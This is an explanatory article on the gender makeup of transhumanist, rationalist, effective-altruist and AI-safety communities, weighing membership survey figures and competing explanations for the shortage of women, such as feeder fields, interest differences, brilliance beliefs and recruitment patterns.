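# Gender composition and masculinist culture in futurist and AI-safety communities

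## The communities, the critics and the claims in dispute

Transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism and AI safety are four overlapping communities concerned with advanced technology and the future of humanity. They developed between the late 1980s and the 2010s, largely around the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford, and their ideas now influence AI companies, philanthropy and government. Most of their members are men. In effective altruism the share was more than 70%, according to a 2020 survey that TIME cited in 2023. Critics, including feminist scholars and women who have left the communities, argue that the male majority goes together with a culture that harms women and a narrow idea of what the future should hold. Members have responded with reforms and rebuttals, but the two sides often argue about different claims.

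### Four communities

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, but an organised movement did not appear until the end of the 1980s, in California. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, traces it to the journal *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1989, and to the Extropy Institute, founded in 1992. The extropians used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Like transhumanists generally, they wanted technology to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of human biology. Many were also libertarians, and they debated schemes such as privatising the air and the oceans.

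Their mailing list probably mattered more in the long run than their journal. Its contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In February 1998, Bostrom used the list to launch the World Transhumanist Association. Its mission, according to his *Announcement* (1998), was to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. The transhumanist movement still skews male and is overwhelmingly white, according to Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022), although one of its best-known thinkers, the inventor and chief executive Martine Rothblatt, has campaigned for transgender rights.

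The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study probability and the common errors of human judgement to reason better, and many of them worry that people will build an AI they cannot control. Yudkowsky had already co-founded an institute to work on that problem in 2000.

Effective altruism (EA) began as a small philanthropic movement against world poverty. Effective altruists look for how to do the most good with a given sum of money or career, and thousands of them have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity. By 2023 the movement had at least 371 active chapters in more than 40 countries, according to TIME. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, runs the movement's conferences and online forum. Its Community Health team receives complaints about behaviour in the community.

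In the early 2010s part of the movement turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now a leading critic, explains the partly arithmetical reasoning behind it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). About 1.3 billion people live in poverty today, while Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people living in simulated worlds. If all of them count, making sure that they come to exist matters more than almost anything one could do for people in poverty today. By this reasoning, advanced AI is an obvious thing to work on, because many longtermists regard it as a possible cause of human extinction.

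AI safety, meaning research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, drew much of its early membership from the older communities. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how people interested in EA, longtermism and extinction risk merged into a single community. It attributes the community's cohesion to shared activities, namely web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this activity took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the researchers who built this separate community left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths too. Several of the critics come from a different community, usually called AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination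 by systems already in use.

### What they share and where they differ

Some people connect nearly all of these groups. Bostrom posted on the extropian list, co-founded the transhumanist association, and ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. He also wrote a founding paper of longtermism and the book *Superintelligence*, which student AI-safety groups read. Funding also connects the groups. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded two institutes that study extinction risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, funded a large programme of longtermist grants, which ended when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The communities also share the habit of expected-value reasoning, in which people multiply how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability and compare the results. Effective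 altruists use it to choose between charities, and longtermists use it to rank threats to humanity.

The communities also differ. A donor who buys malaria nets may have no wish to live forever. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists surveyed by the company AE Studio, who work across more than ten causes, generally considered AI risk a less promising cause than some others and were lukewarm about longtermism. Transhumanists disagree about politics. The sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the association that Bostrom co-founded, has argued for a democratic transhumanism against the free-market version of More and the extropians.

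In the *EA Survey 2022*, people had become less likely to first hear of EA through LessWrong or the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, and more likely to do so through local groups, podcasts or the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

AI safety has changed the most. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Their definition of safety includes work on interpreting and securing AI models, so the count probably includes many authors who have never attended an EA meeting. But the founding circle may still shape the field's culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, describes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, its disproportionate influence on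 policy, and the risk of a monoculture in which everyone starts from the same assumptions.

The distinctions between these communities matter because writers often apply a finding about one to the others. The politics of a 1990s mailing list are weak evidence about people who fund vaccines today. A count of women in effective altruism does not show how many women write safety papers at Google.

### Masculinist culture

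Gender composition means the shares of men, women and non-binary people in a group, so anyone with a good membership list can check for a male majority. Masculinist culture is harder to observe. It consists of norms, images and habits that treat traits coded as male as the standard of worth or reason. For example, a discussion group might reward the quickest and most combative speaker and treat any mention of feeling or personal experience as a lapse in rigour. Its members need not think less of women, and a combative woman may do better there than a hesitant man.

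Sexism is treating people worse because of their sex, or holding beliefs that excuse such treatment. A grant-maker who trusts a man's application more than an equally good one from a woman is being sexist, even in a mostly female group. Misogyny is hostility or contempt towards women, as when people send a woman abuse for reporting harassment. Any of these can occur without the others, although critics of the four communities often allege several at once.

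Reason has long been associated with men. Farman notes that women were once excluded from politics because they were thought to have less reason than men. A community that makes reason its highest value could inherit that association without anyone intending it. Farman also cites the philosopher Susan Levin, who objects that transhumanists tend to dismiss emotions as irrational, although neuroscientists have found that good decisions depend on them.

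The definition becomes too broad, however, if reason itself counts as a male-coded trait. Every group that prizes evidence would then be masculinist, including a hospital that requires controlled trials before it adopts a drug. A critic therefore has to show more than a fondness for probabilities. It would be relevant, for instance, if members demanded far stronger proof of a woman's complaint than of other things they readily believe.

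### Three claims

The composition claim is that these communities are heavily male. The culture claim is that their norms favour men and expose women to harm. The content claim is that their makeup shapes which futures and risks they take seriously.

None of these three claims entails another. A mountain-rescue team might have nineteen men and one woman, give her the same standing as everybody else, and go wherever emergency calls require. The composition claim would be true of that team, and the culture and content claims would be false. A law firm might have as many women as men and take whatever work its clients bring, while its partners laugh off complaints about a senior colleague. Only the culture claim would be true there. A well-run medical charity, half of it women, might take up maternal health because several of the women had nearly died in childbirth. The content claim would be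 true because the charity's membership shaped its work, but the other two would be false because it has no male majority and nobody is mistreated.

Gender composition, culture and agenda may reinforce each other. A hostile culture can drive women out and so keep the majority male, and an agenda that interests few women can have the same effect without any hostility. These causal claims need their own evidence, because a survey that finds few women does not establish why there are few.

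### The critics and the replies

Much of the criticism now uses the label TESCREAL. Torres coined it while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models and now leads the research institute DAIR. Torres explains in Truthdig that the acronym was meant to avoid repeating seven long words: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (a variety of transhumanism that aims to merge humans with machines and spread into space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared. Torres groups them together because the same people shaped several of them, and calls anyone with links to more than one a "TESCREAList".

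The paper, published in *First Monday* in 2024, traces the drive to build human-level AI back to Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises it as finding that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building such AI. Sexism comes last in DAIR's list of five prejudices, after racism, xenophobia, classism and ableism, so gender is one part of a larger argument. Silva and Oduro build on the paper to argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people.

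Other critics start from gender. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at EA conferences, wrote on an EA forum in November 2022 that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities in the movement. The following year, she was one of seven women who described misconduct to TIME. Scholars such as Katherine Hayles have criticized the ideas. Hayles disputes the belief that a mind could leave its body and run on a computer.

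The fullest reply to Torres from inside these communities is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan concedes that the label identifies some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to speed up, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as shared beliefs, as if everybody who holds one of the seven views held them all. Torres's test for a TESCREAList makes that mistake easy, because it requires only links to more than one of the ideologies.

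The objection weakens the case for the bundle more than the claims about gender, since effective altruism can be mostly male whether or not it belongs with cosmism. Brennan also challenges the content claim directly, arguing that longtermists and their critics disagree mainly about facts. On this view, people who think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. If Brennan is right, arguments, rather than the community's makeup, explain the agenda. A defender of the content claim can reply that people's social circles affect which arguments they hear and find plausible. Settling the matter would require comparing men and women who have encountered the same arguments.

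The usual reply to the culture claim is to ask whether the community is any worse than its surroundings. Julia Wise of CEA acknowledged to TIME that members had reported sexual harassment, but asked how one could tell a problem of the community from a problem of the Bay Area or of society at large. CEA and other organisations have also changed some of their procedures, but this doesn't show whether the problem is specific to the community.

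### Which evidence bears on which claim

Membership surveys provide evidence about the composition claim but little about the other two. They are subject to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people who join, stay or answer a survey differ from those who do not. For example, if women who are gradually leaving a movement stop answering its surveys, the results will overstate the share of men and miss the people who know most about why women leave.

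The content claim rests partly on theory, which gives reasons to expect that a group's makeup will influence its picture of the future. Close readings of books, images and projects can show what that picture contains, but not that a more mixed group would have produced a different one. Surveys of men's and women's attitudes, and studies of what male and female researchers publish, come closer to showing this because they compare men and women directly. But women who choose a career in AI may think differently from other women.

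The evidence for the culture claim consists of observed debates, personal accounts, press reports and formal investigations. Online debates show how some members speak in public, but the most active posters are rarely typical. A well-documented account can establish that something happened to someone. Judging whether it happens more often in these communities than elsewhere requires a base rate (its frequency in a comparison population), and journalists seldom have the figures to make that comparison. Investigators can question both sides and examine documents, but most investigations cover a single person or organisation.

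## How many women belong, according to membership surveys

Men outnumber women in all four communities, but by very different margins. About two thirds of respondents to effective altruism's own survey are men, as are eight or nine in ten readers of the main rationalist websites. About nine in ten respondents were men in both a 2008 survey of organised transhumanists and a 2024 survey of AI alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The newest entrants to AI safety are more mixed, with women making up almost a third of applicants to one leading training programme in 2026.

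Nearly all these figures come from voluntary surveys, so they indicate the rough size of the male majority more reliably than small changes in it.

### Transhumanists

More than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association answered its 2004 and 2005 questionnaires, according to *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007). About 45% of the respondents lived in the United States, roughly the same proportion as in the whole membership. This match is a useful check on the sample, but only for country of residence.

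The association released a third survey in January 2008, and 90% of the respondents were men. Reynolds (2008) reports this figure in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical blog post, and calls the result predictable. The figure is almost nineteen years old and covers the association, not the wider movement. According to Hughes, the earlier surveys were partly meant to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. Someone could agree with all ten without joining any group, and nobody knows how many such people are women.

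### Rationalists

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers since 2009, though not every year. They recruit mainly by posting a link on the site, and they don't require respondents to be active there. In 2023, almost a quarter of respondents had never registered an account.

The 2011 survey had 1,090 participants, of whom 89% were male and 8.4% female. The share of women had tripled since 2009, when only 166 people answered, but has changed little since 2011. *2022 Survey Results* lists 21 women, or 11.5%, in a census with 186 responses. In 2023, with 558 responses, 10.7% gave their sex at birth as female, and in 2024, with 279 responses, 8.4% did. The apparent decline since 2022 means little, because the 2024 figure represents 23 people, and another ten women would have restored the 2022 level.

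The census has also shrunk. It drew 3,083 responses in 2016, eleven times as many as in 2024, and the people who still answer may be unusually attached to the site. The organiser ran it again in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys* index doesn't list its results.

The survey run by Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex, reaches far more people because every subscriber gets it by email. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses. Respondents were 87.8% male and 12.1% female, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), by the organiser of the LessWrong census. The organiser relied heavily on AI to write the analysis code and tells readers to be suspicious of it, but the result fits the organiser's impression that men make up 80 to 90% of attendees at in-person meetups.

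### Effective altruism

The EA Survey is the longest-running survey with large samples. Anyone who considers themselves involved in effective altruism can take it. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, 1,916 of whom answered the question about gender.

| Year | People who gave a gender | Men | Women | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
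| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 4.9% |

Men's share fell by eight percentage points between 2014 and 2018 and has stayed between 66% and 71% since. The figure of more than 70% that TIME cited is from 2020, when men's share was near the top of that range. The drop in women's share from 2022 to 2024 is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the number of people answering the question fell by two fifths in that time, so the drop may reflect who stopped answering rather than who left the community.

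Women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of people who joined early on. This could be because the movement now recruits more women, or because women leave faster than men. Suppose 50 women and 50 men join every year, and each year's intake then loses ten women and five men annually. After two years, an intake would be down to 30 women and 40 men, while the newest would still be evenly split, even though recruitment had not changed. The analysis of the 2022 survey compared the same intakes across successive surveys and found no consistent sign that women were leaving faster than men.

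That result is a little puzzling. If newer intakes include more women and women don't leave faster than men, women's overall share should be rising slowly, but it hasn't risen since 2018. The newer intakes may be too small to shift the overall share, or the comparison may have missed some women who left.

The share of women also varies widely between kinds of work. In 2024, 20.2% of men but only 14% of women gave research as their main career strategy. Men were also more likely to be earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary (17.2% against 9.9%). Women were more likely to be building organisational skills (13% against 7.8%) or working on community building (8.5% against 5%). Because men outnumber women overall, these rates imply that women were roughly one in five of those pursuing research and two in five of those pursuing organisational or community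 work.

### AI safety

The most widely quoted figure for AI safety comes from AE Studio, which surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists early in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the company recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum and offering to donate $40 for each eligible response. The researchers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

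The sample included senior people, but it came largely through a website whose readers are about nine-tenths male. A safety researcher who read neither forum was unlikely to hear of the survey. The ratio may therefore describe the part of the field closest to the rationalist community better than the field as a whole. The sample also contained only about a dozen women, which weakens any claim about how their opinions differ from men's.

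MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 trainees with about 100 mentors in each cohort, counts everyone who applies and gives a gender, regardless of which websites they read. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 4.6 male applicants for every female one, so women were about 18% of the two groups combined. The ratio was four to one (20% female) among the trainees it accepted and twelve to one (8% female) among the mentors, who are established researchers.

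Since then the applicant pool has become more balanced. The figures below are calculated from counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers the seventh to tenth cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2026. The last column shows how many of the applicants who passed the mentors' bar were women.

| Cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Men | Women | Non-binary | Women among those who passed |
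|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 72.9% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 14 of 47 |
| 8 | 845 | 70.7% | 27.0% | 2.4% | 12 of 56 |
| 9 | 700 | 69.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% | 21 of 68 |
| 10 | 1,373 | 66.9% | 31.3% | 1.8% | 30 of 107 |

Women's share of MATS applicants rose in every cohort, and the number of women applying more than tripled, from 126 to 430. Women and men passed selection at almost the same rate (7.8% and 8.2% across the four cohorts), so the gap between the sexes at MATS arises mostly from who applies.

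The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. About 2,200 people applied to the tenth cohort, so more than a third of them are missing from the count. For the summer of 2024, MATS reported at the time that men outnumbered women among applicants by 2.6 to 1, which would put women at 28%, higher than in the seventh cohort. But it now reports that it collected no demographic data for the sixth cohort, which ran that summer. Even so, women's share for every later cohort is well above the 18% of 2023–24.

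These numbers look less unusual when compared with the professions that supply the field. Men make up roughly 80% of software engineers and of physicists, and about 60% of mathematicians. AE Studio's alignment researchers and the MATS mentors were more heavily male than any of these groups. Recent MATS applicants are more evenly split by gender than software engineers, though this comparison makes the programme look slightly more balanced than it should, because MATS also recruits for policy work.

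### Transgender and non-binary members

The ratio of men to women in a survey depends on whether it asks about sex at birth or gender. The LessWrong census asks about both. In 2024, 251 respondents gave their sex at birth as male and 23 as female, a ratio of about 11 to 1. On the gender question, 222 were men and 32 were women, or about 7 to 1. The difference is mostly due to transgender women, who were 14 of the 32 women. In 2023, when the census had twice as many respondents, the two ratios were about 8 to 1 and 5 to 1.

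The first ratio is useful for studying whether girls grow up to take an interest in rationalism, and the second for studying how many women are in the community today. The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The Astral Codex Ten result of 12.1% is a count by sex, so the matching figure for LessWrong in 2024 is the 8.4% who were female, not the 11.7% who were women.

A ratio of men to women also leaves out anyone who is neither. In the 2024 census, 19 people, or 7% of those who answered the gender question, were non-binary or chose another description. In the EA Survey, the equivalent group has grown from 1.6% to 4.9%, and most of its members are non-binary. Without them, men's share in the 2024 survey would be 72% instead of 69%. At MATS, where women's share of applicants has grown, the non-binary share has fallen from 2.7% to 1.8%, but the difference is only a few people in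 each cohort.

The EA Survey lets people choose "man", "woman" or "non-binary", or describe themselves. Transgender women who choose "woman" are counted as women, so the published results can't show how many respondents are transgender. When comparing groups, the 2022 survey's analysts put everyone who hadn't chosen "man" into one category because the smaller groups were too small to analyse separately. Any finding about "non-men" in that survey therefore mostly describes women.

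### Who answers

No list of effective altruists or rationalists exists, so researchers can't draw a random sample or correct a skewed one by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The EA Survey's organizers acknowledge that nobody knows the movement's true composition. They suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond, in which case the results mainly describe the more committed members.

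The communities also overlap. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% answered "sorta". Many people probably fill in both communities' surveys, so adding the counts would include them twice.

How a survey recruits respondents can change the share of women it finds, even within one community. About a third of the effective altruists in AE Studio's 2024 survey were women, compared with about a quarter in that year's EA Survey. AE Studio's EA questionnaire was for people who did not do technical alignment work. Most people who do that work are men, so this would explain some of the gap. The rest may be due to who happened to see the forum post.

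It is hard to say whether these surveys overstate or understate the share of women. Women may be more likely than men to answer surveys in general. In the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, 55.4% of respondents were women, compared with about half of the adult population. The same pattern in these communities would inflate the measured share of women, but women who feel unwelcome may stop responding, which would lower it.

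But the errors would have to be very large to create a male majority where none existed. If effective altruism were evenly split, men would have to be 2.6 times as likely as women to take the EA Survey to produce its results. For LessWrong, based on the 2024 gender question, they would have to be seven times as likely. A change of two or three points between surveys, however, could result from a forum post reaching a slightly different audience.

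## Explanations for the shortage of women

People usually explain the shortage of women in these communities by where members come from, what interests them or how others treat them. These explanations differ mainly in the stage at which they predict the shortage will appear.

| Explanation | When women should go missing | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members come from male-heavy fields such as computing, physics and philosophy | Before they hear of the community | The community is much more male than those fields |
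| Men and women differ in their average interests | Before or soon after first contact | Men and women with the same interests still end up in different places |
| Women avoid groups that think success needs innate brilliance | Before they apply or join | Fields that prize brilliance have as many women as others |
| Men recruit their friends, who are mostly men | At first contact | Recruits who came through friends include more women than other recruits |
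| Members treat women badly | After first contact | Women stay as long as men |

A sixth explanation is that women join and then leave, but this is incomplete without the reason they leave. The reason could be how people treat them, boredom with the conversation or a lack of time.

### Male-heavy feeder fields

Suppose a community is 90% male and recruits only from a field that is 80% male. If men and women in the field were equally likely to join and stay, 20 of every 100 members would be women, but only 10 are. An evenly split community would have 50, so this one is 40 women short, and the field's gender imbalance accounts for 30 of them, or three quarters.

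That answer gives the field a larger share because it counts the field's effect first. The field has four men for every woman and the community has nine, so men in the field must be 9/4, or 2.25, times as likely as women to join and stay. Starting from an even population, that factor alone would produce a community that was 69% male. The field would then account for the remaining 21 of the 40 percentage points, or about half. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios gives log 4 / log 9, or 63%, regardless of order. By any of these measures, the field explains at least half of the imbalance, but something else must account for the 2.25-fold difference.

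Comparisons with the fields that feed these communities give mixed results. Women earned 18.6% of American doctorates in computer science, 18.0% in physics, 28.6% in mathematics and 31.4% in philosophy, according to 2011 figures in Edge's *The En-Gendering Of Genius*. Computer science had 4.4 men for every woman, while the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had almost nine, so recruitment from computer science would leave a factor of about two unexplained. But recent applicants to MATS had only about two men for every woman, a lower ratio than in computer science. Effective altruism, at 2.6 to one, is close to mathematics, but it also recruits from many other subjects, so a fair test would require data on what its members studied.

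Even a perfect match would only move the question back a step, to why computing and physics are so male.

### Alexander's argument about interests

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, addressed that question in 2017 on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Some commenters had defended harsh measures against offensive male libertarians because libertarianism needed more women. Alexander replied that a movement's share of women depends on much more than how respectful its men are. About 47% of Donald Trump's voters were women, and women outnumber men among churchgoing Catholics. Reddit forums for men's rights and for the anti-feminist Gamergate campaign were about 10% female, while the site's libertarian forum was 5.5% female. Alexander listed utilitarians and transhumanists among the groups with similarly few women.

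These examples show that offensive attitudes can't be the only thing that determines a group's gender ratio. They are weaker evidence that such attitudes make no difference, because a woman can vote for a candidate without spending time with his other supporters, while going to a rationalist meetup mostly means spending time with the other members. A better test would track one community's gender ratio as its norms changed.

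Alexander's own explanation relies on research into vocational interests. The psychologist Richard Lippa found that men are, on average, more interested in things and women in people, with a difference of 1.18 standard deviations (d = 1.18). If interests follow a bell curve, the average man has a stronger preference for things than about 88% of women.

A difference that large could produce the ratios seen in these communities. Suppose equal numbers of men and women hear of a group, and it attracts everyone whose preference for things is above the midpoint between the male and female averages. The group would have 2.6 men for every woman. If it attracted only people at least one standard deviation above the midpoint, it would have about six men for every woman. It is harder to establish whether people join these groups because of an interest in things.

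*Contra Grant On Exaggerated Differences*, published on Slate Star Codex in August 2017, sets out the fuller case. Alexander wrote it after the organisational psychologist Adam Grant criticised a Google employee's memo about women in technology. About 20% of American high-school students in advanced computer science classes were girls, and women made up roughly the same share of computer science graduates and technology workers. Alexander inferred that nothing at university or work was driving women out. In medicine, women favoured specialties such as paediatrics and psychiatry, while men favoured surgery and radiology. Women were about 45% of mathematics undergraduates, which Alexander attributed to many mathematics graduates becoming teachers.

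He also cited evidence that hormones play a part. Women with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that exposes them to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth, report more interest in things than other women do. In one study of 125 people, this difference was more than half as large as the gap between men and women without the condition. The researchers cautioned that the condition also affects the body in ways that might change how others treat these girls.

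Grant replied point by point, and Alexander published the reply under the essay. Grant accepted that interests matter more than ability here, but argued that culture shapes those interests. He added that research on interests has a second dimension, data versus ideas, and that men and women are equally interested in data. This matters for rationalists and effective altruists, who spend far more time on arguments and estimates than on machines. Alexander counts abstract systems as "things", but he admitted in the first essay that he had no great proof of the connection.

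Alexander expects women to prefer work that involves helping, children and animals, which makes effective altruism an awkward case for the theory, since the movement pays for malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming. The theory fits better within the movement, where women are more likely than men to choose community building and less likely to choose research. But the same charity can be described as helping people or as analysing systems, so the theory doesn't clearly predict who will join.

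### Later research on interests

In *The power of many small sex differences in cognition, personality, and interests*, Herlitz, Frostegård and colleagues (2026) tested 2,767 Swedes aged 35 to 45 and recorded their occupations. Interest in things had by far the largest sex difference of the 13 measures, at d = 1.11, which confirms the size found in earlier work. It also best predicted the share of women in a person's occupation.

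The researchers then compared men and women with the same psychological profile. A man with a typically male profile would be expected to work in an occupation that was 43.4% female, and a woman with a typically female profile in one that was 61.5% female. Giving the man the woman's profile closed 9.7 points of this 18.1-point gap. The other 8.4 points remained between men and women with identical profiles, and could reflect discrimination, family life or interests that the tests missed. The participants were unusually well-educated volunteers, and the study can't show that interests cause career choices. Still, the results suggest that interests are an important part of the explanation, though much of the gap remains unexplained.

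The age at which the difference appears is less clear than Alexander suggested when he wrote that the gap in computing goes back about as young as anybody has checked. In *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests* (2025), the gap between boys and girls in hands-on, practical interests was d = 0.21 in fifth grade, 0.60 in ninth and 0.88 in twelfth. Both puberty and growing up in a culture with firm ideas about men's work could widen the gap in this way. The pattern's long history doesn't settle its cause either. *Sex differences in adolescents' occupational aspirations* (2022) describes a 1918 study in which almost twelve boys for every girl wanted to work with engines, but few girls in 1918 had any prospect of such a job.

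Alexander also argued that sexism seemed an unlikely cause because women were 55% of computing students in Thailand and 41% in Iran, but only 30% in Sweden. He connected this to a study that found larger personality differences between the sexes in more gender-equal countries. Grant answered that the study attributed this mainly to changes in men. *Linking gender differences with gender equality* (2023), a review, found few studies of how vocational interests vary with equality, and the results differed by type of interest. *Mind the gender gap* (2023) adds that strong stereotypes about gender and science persist in the countries that people cite as examples of high equality and large differences.

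### Brilliance

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two co-authors had already proposed a different explanation. They asked more than 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines how far success in their field depended on a raw talent that cannot be taught. Women earned a smaller share of doctorates in fields whose members believed more strongly that it did, with a correlation of about −0.6. The researchers argued that people associate brilliance with men, which discourages women from entering fields that seem to require it. This would explain why philosophy, which needs no machines or laboratories, has a smaller share of women than molecular biology.

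The idea fits communities that admire intelligence as openly as rationalists do. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, a 2025 review, proposes that people can feel they don't belong when a field is thought to require brilliance and their group is thought to lack it. That feeling can lower both their achievement and their numbers in the field.

Alexander criticized the study within days, again on Slate Star Codex. He argued that academics' beliefs might simply reflect the mathematical ability each field demands. By his calculation, a field's average score on the mathematics section of the GRE, a test for admission to American graduate schools, correlated with its share of women at −0.82. In 2015 he thus attributed much of the imbalance to differences in measured mathematical ability, which fits poorly with his 2017 claim that ability did not differ at the relevant level and that interests mattered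 instead.

That July, the economists Ginther and Kahn made a related criticism in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*. When they added separate mathematics and verbal scores, and the ratio between them, to a statistical model of 28 fields, the effect of brilliance beliefs shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They still thought stereotypes mattered, but gave more weight to the beliefs of parents and teachers, which reach girls much earlier than those of professors.

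Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, objected that the three new variables were almost redundant. Any two of them almost determine the third, so the model can't reliably separate their effects. A common measure of this problem should stay below 10, but it averaged more than 1,100 in their critics' main models. One result absurdly implied that a modest rise in the ratio of mathematics to verbal scores would cut women's share by 17 standard deviations. In 22 other models, brilliance beliefs still predicted the share of women.

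The reply answers the technical objection well, but mathematics remains relevant. When Cimpian and Leslie added only the mathematics score to their model, both factors mattered, and mathematics had the larger effect (−0.63, against −0.37 for brilliance beliefs). With only 28 fields, small choices about method can change which results are significant. Neither side studied effective altruists or rationalists.

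Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real professions. In *Gender representation begets gender representation* (2026), Lourenco, Novick and colleagues showed 399 Americans a fictional job advertisement that stressed either brilliance or dedication and described the staff as either 75% men or 75% women. Women were more interested in the job when most of the staff were women, while men's interest barely changed. Women also expected to belong more in a mostly female workplace that stressed brilliance than in a mostly male one that stressed dedication. In the mostly male workplace, whether the advertisement stressed brilliance or dedication made no reliable difference to how much women expected to belong.

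People may respond differently to a real job than to an imagined one. But if the result holds for real choices, a male majority helps to sustain itself, whatever first caused it, and a group is unlikely to attract many more women just by no longer praising genius.

### How men and women find effective altruism

Friend-to-friend recruitment might also perpetuate a majority. The EA Survey, which asks people where they first heard of the movement, allows a rough test. In 2024, about a quarter of women had first heard of it from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. Women were also more likely to have found it through the careers charity 80,000 Hours (19.5% against 14.3%) or a local or university group (11.4% against 7.2%). Men were more likely to have found it through Astral Codex Ten (9.9% against 3.4%) or LessWrong (7.7% against 3.6%).

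Given how many men and women took the survey, these rates imply that women were about 39% of respondents who came through personal contacts, but only 12% of those who came through Astral Codex Ten and 15% through LessWrong. Women were 28% of all respondents, leaving out those who were non-binary. Personal recruitment therefore seems to make the movement less male.

A mostly male community can become less male by recruiting through friends, even if members mostly recruit people of their own sex. Suppose three quarters of the people whom members recruit are of the recruiter's own sex. A community that is 72% male would then bring in recruits who were 61% male, because its women would mostly recruit women and a quarter of the men's recruits would also be women. Recruiting through friends slows the move towards an even split, but it can't create a male majority. The three quarters is only an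 illustration, because the published results don't include the friends' sex.

The rationalist websites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten now account for little of the imbalance in effective altruism. Excluding everyone who first heard of the movement through either site would raise women's share in 2024 from 28% to about 30%. The sites probably mattered more in the past. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and men's share fell over the next few years as that became less common. The sites may also affect who stays interested, since 29% of men but only 13% of women said that Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved.

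All these figures describe people who joined. They can't show how many women read about effective altruism and decided it wasn't for them.

### Women who come once

*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* uses attendance records to track what people did after first contact, counting how often they came to Effective Altruism London's events over about two years up to 2018.

| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
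|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 473 | 481 | 50.4% |
| 2–3 | 114 | 83 | 42.1% |
| 4–6 | 50 | 25 | 33.3% |
| 7–19 | 33 | 8 | 19.5% |
| 20 or more | 11 | 4 | 26.7% |

31% of the men came back at least once, compared with 20% of the women, and men were more than three times as likely as women to attend seven or more events. Whatever effect feeder fields and interests had in London, they did not stop women from attending in the first place. But the type of event may matter. Men made up 60 to 70% of those at socials, while lectures and career coaching were more evenly balanced, so some women may have come for a talk without wanting to join a social circle.

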